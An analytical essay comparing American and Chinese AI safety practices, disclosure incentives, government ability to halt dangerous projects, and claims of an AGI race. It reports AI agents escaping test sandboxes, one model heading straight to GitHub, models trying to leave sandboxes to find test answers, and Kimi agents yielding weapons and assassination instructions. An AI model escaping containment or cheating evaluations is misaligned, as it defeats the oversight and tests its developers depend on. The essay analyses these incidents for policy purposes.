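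But Chinese companies have less reason to make such an event public. Chinese rules require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, not to the public. American federal law doesn't require public disclosure either, but the victim of the OpenAI attack, Hugging Face, was the first to make it public, and a Chinese victim might feel less free to speak. Z.ai has taken down its public list of software weaknesses that its model had found and now says it will publish through state databases. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer drew on Beijing's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that it would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what happened.

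A company's silence is weaker evidence that no escape happened if the company was unlikely to disclose one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese and an American lab each have a 50% chance of a serious escape in a given year, and that the American lab would disclose it 80% of the time and the Chinese lab 10% of the time. If neither reports anything, the chance that an escape happened falls to about 17% for the American lab but only to 47% for the Chinese one. A breach of a foreign organisation would be harder to hide, so the lack of known foreign victims is slightly better evidence than the companies' silence.

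American labs may also have had more escapes because their agents are better hackers and they run more of them. A weaker model might have tried to leave the same sandbox and failed. One way around this problem is to give different models the same opportunity to cheat, as Alibaba researchers did with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and Alibaba in a September paper that Colville describes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, and they were testing their employer's competitors. Still, the result does not support the idea that Chinese labs have had fewer known escapes because their models are better behaved.

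### Publishing the weights

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them, which makes them easier to study. Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested Kimi K3 in its own misconfigured sandbox and saw the model go straight to GitHub, behaviour that Moonshot had not mentioned when it reported the model's misbehaviour. Outsiders can partly make up for what developers leave out, though they cannot see what happened during training. With a closed model, the company decides who may inspect its internals and can withdraw access.

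The drawback of publishing weights is that the developer can never recall them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release. The order could work because Anthropic ran the model itself. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers used Kimi agents to obtain instructions for assassinations and biological weapons. Moonshot can add safeguards only to its own service, because anyone who has already downloaded K3 can keep the old version or remove its safeguards through further training.

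Publishing a model well behind the frontier adds little danger, because criminals could already use something similar. But K3 reportedly matched the best American systems on some tests, though at 2.8 trillion parameters it needs more computing power than most individuals can afford. If a Chinese company published an AGI in the same way, no government, including China's, could ensure that every copy stayed under control.

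Chinese developers chose to publish their models mainly for practical reasons rather than out of indifference to safety. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that American chip controls leave them with less hardware, and that publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it for them. American companies publish some models too, and in July more than 20 firms, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged Washington not to restrict Chinese models.

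Chinese developers may stop releasing open-weight models before AGI arrives. Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech in July, but also called for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September. By late October China had new export controls on AI, but Concordia did not think they would end open-weight release.

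### Care taken and harm caused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more visible care than any Chinese developer. They publish more tests, give more outsiders access and employ more people to work on loss of control. Some of this difference must be real, because secrecy alone can't explain why DeepSeek's safeguards failed so easily when outsiders tested them. But the American companies' models have also done more known harm to outside organisations. A company with more powerful models needs to take more care to be equally safe, and nobody has measured whether the American companies' extra care makes up for their models' extra power.

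The difference is also smallest on existential safety, where an AGI would need the most care. This category covers plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. No company scored above D+, and the graders called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". An American lead therefore has some safety value if Anthropic or OpenAI holds it and uses the time to improve its work on existential safety. If xAI held the lead, these grades would give no reason to prefer it to Z.ai or Alibaba.

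## Which government would be likelier to stop a dangerous project?

A company that is losing control of a model may not stop in time, or may not want to. Its government would then have to step in, and some people who fear loss of control think Beijing would do so sooner than Washington. They consider the Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with keeping power its worst trait, but reason that it would lead the party to treat an uncontrollable AI as a rival, which might protect everyone.

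### A party that wants brakes

This argument draws on Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership. In May 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity. By Shih's account, Ding said that China should invest in AI but should not go all out before it knew where the brakes were. Shih thought the party wanted a way to stop everything because it was afraid that somebody abroad, in China or even inside the party would use AI to take its power.

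Shih expected the party to put people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI to slow or stop the work if necessary, rather than set up a grand new committee. He was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut its AI down. He inferred this from the teams that he said exist at every major Chinese internet company.

Patel objected that officials had greeted DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm and that Xi had told industry leaders to speed up. Shih replied that the party wants both AI and a way to stop it, and will spend heavily on AI. Patel then asked what would make the party shut it down. Shih gave the example of a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could control it.

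That example gives reason to doubt that the party would catch a rogue AI. A system with hidden aims would have no reason to mention Falun Gong, so a person watching for forbidden content would see nothing wrong. Shih mostly described the party's fear of people using AI against it, though he also said the party worries that AGI will "take off" and undermine its authority. Still, a team that can shut down a model for political reasons can also do so for technical ones, if someone warns the team in time.

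### What Chinese leaders say they fear

Xi was asking for AI laws and better risk monitoring before Shih gave his interview, as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records. His language became stronger in 2026. In January he warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies in general. On 8 July he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a phrase that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation. Nine days later he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. The speech, published as *Full text* (2026), also promises to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

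Premier Li Qiang had also told a business conference in June that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent, according to ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026).

What Xi meant is less clear. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains his first known warning about loss of control specific to AI. She thinks he may have had unpredictable systems in mind, but sees no clear sign that he shares the worries of alignment researchers. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can also mean that it obeys the party, resists hackers or runs on Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a real change in the speech, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the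 end of their remarks. She adds that China wants to look like a credible leader to people abroad who fear AI.

The most detailed official warning is closer to Shih's description. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks, including a threat to the security of the regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He put "hostile forces" that use deepfakes and social media bots to spread political rumours at the top of his list. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that he sees AI mainly as a matter of political control, technological independence and foreign rivalry. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* reports that he did not mention existential risk or slowing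 down.

China's internet regulator has been more explicit about rogue AI than the country's spy chief. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a September 2024 safety framework in which the regulator's experts did not rule out a future AI copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. A year later, they added that the AI's intelligence might suddenly leap before this happened. A commentary on the regulator's website linked the updated framework to threats to human survival.

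Some Chinese officials understand the danger. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold this view will regulate AI readily, but they may be slow to believe a report that a system has escaped its developers' control.

### What the Chinese rules are for

China regulates AI much more than the United States does. People who trust it to stop a dangerous project point to several of its controls, but most of these serve other purposes.

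The oldest of these controls requires Chinese companies to register their algorithms with the internet regulator, which reviews them before the public can use them. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in an Arabic newspaper column, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), that the main aim is to check whether models comply with censorship. The review also comes too late to prevent escapes during internal testing, such as that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

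China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, aim instead to protect people from emotional attachment to companion chatbots, which can draw vulnerable users into self-harm or suicide. Sacks found Chinese companies so anxious about the rules that some had removed their AI agents from app stores. The rules are stricter than anything comparable in the West, but they would not help anyone restrain a model that resisted shutdown.

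Chinese courts have also ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI. In one case, published by Beijing's labour authorities in December 2025, a company had replaced a man who collected map data with an automated system and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, but the arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice and did not count as such a change. These decisions make automation less profitable and so may slow it a little, though their purpose is social peace. Sacks mentions that the leadership took notice when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and that the party has to respond to some public demands to keep power.

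Guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, address the danger more directly. According to The Straits Times, they call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. In September a report linked to the internet regulator went further, discussing a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and recommending tests before deployment. Both documents show real concern about loss of control, but recommendations are not binding. Lu told DigiChina that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

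In October the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of China's most advanced models and other AI technologies. A spokesperson said this would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But an export rule only affects which foreigners get a model, and does nothing about a model that behaves dangerously inside China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that in recent years China has used the same export-control list to gain leverage over other countries through materials such as rare earths. The ministry required companies to register exports before it issued a final rule, which suggests that it wants to know what they are sending abroad.

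A broader law may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation covering AI models from development to use. According to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, he wants developers to publicly disclose safety risks, accidents and weaknesses. If the government enforced this, Chinese labs would be somewhat less secretive. Wang also promised transition periods and room for trial and error, so the first version may be lenient.

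### Why bad news travels badly in an autocracy

The main objection to relying on the party is that a government can't stop a project if nobody tells it that something is wrong. Two disasters show how this happens.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Its control rods were supposed to shut it down, but in some conditions inserting them briefly raised its power. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but the authorities kept the flaw secret and never properly warned the operators. After the explosion, managers passed on radiation readings from instruments that could not register higher levels. Residents of nearby Pripyat waited about 36 hours for evacuation. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

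A disaster could happen without anyone wanting one, because designers had reason to protect their reputations, managers had reason to report the smaller number, and all of them knew that people who bring bad news often get blamed for it.

China tried to solve the same problem after the SARS epidemic of 2003. It built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections to the national disease-control centre without going through local officials. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials had the hospitals report to them first. On 3 January 2020 police made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for warning his colleagues online. For much of the first half of January, while local politicians held their annual meetings, the city reported no new cases. On 14 January national health officials privately told provincial ones that this was the most serious challenge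 since SARS. On 20 January they told the public that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

Covid is the better guide to how China might handle a dangerous AI, because it shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of the Chinese government. The government learned of the outbreak late, told the public even later, and then acted on a scale no American president could have matched.

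A worried engineer at a Chinese lab can report a danger to the party but can't safely tell the public. Reporting it works only if every official in the chain passes the warning on and the people at the top want to hear it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are four officials and each has an 80% chance of passing the warning on. It would then reach the top only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the engineer could also go to a newspaper, and that independently had a 50% chance of getting the government's attention, the total would rise to about 70%. The second route helps most when the first is unreliable.

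The monitors Shih expects would shorten the chain, since their job would be to look for trouble. But they would also be officials with careers to protect. If Beijing wanted its companies to catch up with America, a monitor who stopped an important training run over an ambiguous test result would have to justify the decision, while one who ignored the result would probably face no consequences. Monitors would be much bolder about Falun Gong, because no superior would complain that they had been too strict.

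American organisations suppress bad news too. Three months before Chernobyl, engineers who worked on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day. But within weeks the engineers testified before a presidential commission, and everyone could read what they said, which made the same mistake harder to repeat.

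### The American brakes

An American engineer can speak out, but the law gives him limited protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Press coverage had helped employees the month before, when Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing valuable shares. OpenAI dropped the practice within days.

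Publicity works best when a company gives up little by fixing the problem. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's dire prediction made headlines, as CBS News reports, but the House speaker still refused to rush safeguards into law. If Congress won't act when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic ask for restraint, it probably won't act on one engineer's warning.

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. The parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and the company soon announced parental controls. Such cases give developers a reason to be careful about dangers that produce many small injuries. A plaintiff who wants a judge to stop a training run has to show that it threatens him in particular, using evidence that only the company holds. If a system escapes for good, it may be too late to sue. Chinese courts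 have also begun to hold AI developers liable. According to Sacks, China's highest court ruled in September that producers and sellers of AI can be liable for injuries and property damage.

States have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which partly addresses the thirteen letter-writers' concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315.

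These laws help governments notice danger but give them little power to stop it. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with billions in revenue could treat as a business expense.

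In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate, by contrast, had voted 99–1 that July to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. But Congress has not passed binding national rules for frontier developers.

Instead the country has a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An honest auditor might find a problem that executives had missed or hidden, but could not make them act on it, and a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord.

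In November Trump told CBS that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put America in "a deep second position" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal*, 2026). He also claimed that China has no guardrails except that "whatever President Xi says goes". He was wrong about the guardrails, since Chinese companies have to register, filter and report a great deal, but Xi's authority explains quite well why Beijing could stop a project so quickly.

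### Noticing, wanting to act, and being able to

The United States is better at noticing danger. It has more independent testers, a press that can print what they find, and some legal protection for employees who speak out. Outsiders have had to do part of this work for China. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get out of its test environment. In October a group with Californian roots reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent gathering information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times. A lab that hides an accident from foreign customers may still tell Beijing, but fear for its reputation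 gives it a reason to say as little as possible.

China's government is slightly more willing to act. It interferes with AI companies to protect jobs and children, enforce censorship and promote national self-reliance, and it has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips although its developers need computing power. A government used to putting other aims ahead of its companies' growth would find it easier to do so for safety. Washington has been readier to punish a company for setting limits on AI, as it did with Anthropic, than for failing to set them. But China's advantage is greatest when a danger looks political, and Beijing has rejected calls for a slowdown as firmly as Washington has. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Chinese officials see such calls as an American attempt to stay dominant, so a warning from American researchers might make them suspicious.

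This balance could change quickly in either country. A bad accident might turn American voters and Congress against a project within months, and China might change course if its top leader alone changed his mind.

China clearly has more power to act. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that leading developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot began reducing their models' hacking abilities while the ban was still a proposal, and that Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. American companies had already restricted their own hacking tools by then, so some of this may have been ordinary prudence. Even so, few American companies would change a product to suit a draft regulation they could fight in court.

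The American government can halt a released model, as the Commerce Department did when it suspended Fable 5 in June, and a president can use emergency powers against a company much faster than Congress can pass a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused work voluntarily. But an American company can sue, lobby and wait for the next election. These checks also make it harder for a president to misuse AGI, and in an emergency they could delay a justified order.

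All this assumes that the dangerous project belongs to a company. If Xi made AGI a national project and staked his authority on it, the party's monitors would be working for the man whose project they were supposed to stop. The party would have good reason to fear a rogue AI, but nobody would be in a position to tell Xi that he was building one. An American president could also push ahead with a secret military project despite his own scientists' warnings. But members of Congress control its budget, some of them would have to know about it, and a scientist who resigned could go to them. China is probably better able to stop a reckless company, once its leaders know there is a problem, and the United States a reckless government.

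## Is China racing to AGI, and who gains from saying so?

The argument for racing depends on somebody else racing already or starting soon. If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, Americans who hurry to build it are taking extra risks to beat a rival that is pursuing other goals. Several specialists on Chinese AI think this is roughly true, and some add that American companies had commercial reasons to spread the idea of a race.

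### Competing in AI and racing to AGI

China competes in AI. Its government wants Chinese companies to sell models abroad, make their own chips and put AI into factories, hospitals and weapons. A state can want all this without believing that AGI will decide who dominates the world. A government that believed this would probably concentrate its computing power on one or two projects, buy every good chip it could get, hide its best results and sacrifice other goals to reach AGI a few months sooner.

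In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that there is a rivalry but object to calling it a "race" because it has no finish line. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it, and that officials who have that in mind should tell the public. They still think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other important industry.

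By this standard, Washington isn't clearly racing to AGI either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior Biden officials tried to keep advanced chips out of China because they worried about AGI. But several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. This goal of winning customers resembles what Beijing says it wants.

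### What Beijing's plans say

The main statement of Chinese policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It aims for more than 70% adoption of applications such as AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

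China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three changed the world, but getting one of them first did not make any country permanently dominant. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Beijing wants "good enough AI" in as much of its industry as possible. He thinks one or two Chinese labs may share Silicon Valley's view of AGI, but considers them a minority.

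The Five-Year Plan also centralises control over where companies build data centres. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) treats this as part of an effort to make AI cheap enough to give away and export. Central control could also be a first step towards a national AGI project, but deciding where data centres go is very different from taking over the chips inside them. Transformer found no concerted government move to pool the country's computing power.

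A secret programme would not appear in these plans. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the Manhattan Project didn't know what the money was for. But if AGI requires computing on the scale that American companies expect, a Chinese project would need huge data centres and many chips, which would be hard to hide.

### Spending and scarcity

Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing. Graylin uses a broader measure and estimates that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year and China $50–80 billion, which is still a ratio of at least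 12 to 1.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. All these estimates are rough, but none suggests that China is trying to outbuild the United States.

China may be unable to race to AGI. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company had enough money but could not get the advanced chips it needed because of export bans. Most Chinese AI companies also have less money than their American rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because they give their best models away. A lab short of chips and money may still want AGI as much as OpenAI does.

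In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and robots. He attributes this to both shortages and Beijing's policy. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will ever lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both argue that an AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world. Someone who counts only data centres could therefore miss part of a Chinese effort to build AGI.

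### Why turn down Nvidia's chips?

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was much more powerful than the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell in China. The offer partly removed the chip shortage that might explain China's restraint, so it came close to testing that explanation. Beijing responded by discouraging its companies from buying the chips. If China's leaders had expected AGI within a few years and thought it would be decisive, they would presumably have taken every chip on offer.

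One other explanation is fear of sabotage. In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them, which the company denied. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) argued that the truth of the claims mattered less than Beijing's use of them to put pressure on Washington in trade talks and push Chinese companies towards domestic hardware.

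American officials also gave Beijing a reason to suspect that the chip sales were a trap. Sacks argued publicly that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China an incentive to build its own. Beijing could conclude from this that buying the chips would weaken Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and leave the country dependent on a rival.

Huawei's chips may also be good enough to make refusal bearable. Graylin says that a Chinese food-delivery company used a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and that the model is only a few months behind the best American ones. If he is right, China can wait for its own industry to improve.

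All of these motives are compatible with wanting AGI eventually. A government that expected AGI in 2028 would have bought the H200s, while one that expected it in 2040 might sensibly protect Huawei. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Beijing isn't in a hurry, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want to build AGI first.

Some Chinese buyers were more eager to get chips. According to an opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, American authorities shut down a smuggling network in January 2026 that had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented company's name before sending them towards China. Two months later, prosecutors charged three people with ordering about 750 servers, containing nearly $170 million worth of restricted chips, and routing them through Thailand. These cases show real demand, though the buyers may have wanted the chips for ordinary chatbots.

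### Signs that China is racing, or may start

The best evidence that China is racing to AGI comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. By November 2026, some Chinese companies were discussing AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea".

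The same post records its author's impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI to be an excellent worker will want to build and sell it, but only someone who expects it to lead quickly to something far more powerful has reason to treat second place as a disaster. Chinese executives could therefore be sincere in what they say about AGI without being in the race that Aschenbrenner described.

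The state is also spending heavily. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Amadori and colleagues also count a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics as a sign of official interest. The state-owned Bank of China was to provide that money over five years, or about $28 billion a year. This is a large sum, but the plan's purpose is much broader than AGI.

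China's military interest in AI is equally ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI. Kennedy (2025) warns in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* that China's policy of joining civilian and military technology is fuelling an AI-powered military buildup. But an army has plenty of uses for AI that falls well short of AGI, such as choosing targets or steering drones. The buildup gives Taiwan and the United States good reason to worry about China, but it would make sense even if Beijing had no interest in AGI.

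Secrecy would be stronger evidence of a race, and there is some. Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they gave away confidential information or were detained as bargaining chips. Graylin says officials scolded DeepSeek for publishing such a good model, then relented when the world admired it. The export restrictions proposed in October 2026 suggest Beijing has since become more protective. But Rendall and colleagues do not yet see anything like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. A country that hoped to surprise its rival with AGI would also be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models.

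According to a JPMorgan analysis, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came close to the best American systems in the summer of 2026. This shows that Chinese labs are capable, but a lab can stay close behind by imitation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Training on a competitor's answers helps a lab keep up at low cost, but it is unlikely to put the lab ahead, because the competitor has to build the better model first.

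China's leaders may also be changing their minds. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers, however, took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

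Aschenbrenner predicted that the party would "wake up" to AGI and then mobilise to build it. The article could be an early sign of that, but a party that believes AI might destroy humanity also has a reason to hold back. Four days later, after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting gave few details.

For now, Beijing seems to be competing hard in AI and letting its companies pursue AGI, but it doesn't seem to be running a state effort to get there first. That could change fast, since the Communist Party can redirect China's companies more easily than Congress can redirect America's.

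### The race as an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race was an American invention. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he argues that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. A race requires both countries to take part, and he finds that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He does see a race to AGI, but mainly among American companies.

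Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" almost entirely by themselves constructed and promoted the idea that an industrial rivalry is a struggle for control of the world. He doesn't deny that China has ambitions. *An AI race for strategic advantage*, an earlier paper he wrote with Cave (2018), acknowledged that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of global leadership in AI. He also doesn't rule out that AI could one day give the leader a lasting advantage.

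In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race". One co-author wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the paper to trace who spread the story and what they wanted.

### What the speakers were asking for

In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

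Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wanted less regulation. In April 2018 the Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government.

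His company later paid to promote the argument on a larger scale. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave more than $85 million to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements describing AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen says that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China.

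California's SB 1047 would have made companies test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. In 2024, a website financed by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", above a link to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022, and was likely to sell more to the government if it took Wang's advice. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright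 limits on training data.

The campaign against state AI laws went national that spring, when companies wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson report that the leader of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May at which Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously, so mentioning China does not always persuade lawmakers. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

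Companies that invoke the race disagree about what it requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls further behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company argues that beating China requires the policy that suits its own business. Since the same premise is used to support opposite policies, most of the argument for either policy must rest on something else.

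### Can a self-interested speaker be right?

The lobbying record shows that some Americans had a motive to exaggerate. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further and describes the "China threat" as a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular industry. That doesn't follow from the motive, because companies can also profit from warnings about a real threat.

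When a speaker has a motive to make a claim, their making it is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that China is racing to AGI. An AI company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the company say it should raise the voter's estimate only to about 43%. Learning about the company's lobbying gives the voter a reason to ignore its claim, but no reason to go below 40%. To go lower, the voter needs evidence about China, such as the AI Plus plan or the refused chips.

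Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that America was falling behind. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but it was a real rival that wanted more, and it caught up within about ten years.

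Many people who believe in the rivalry today also have no financial stake in it. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and the other between superpowers. Kennedy calls the rivalry a "contest of systems", because Chinese law compels companies to share sensitive information with the state. People who hold this view fear that a hostile government will have better weapons, better spies and a large share of the world's computer systems, and this fear does not depend on China racing to AGI. The evidence that China has such ambitions is strong.

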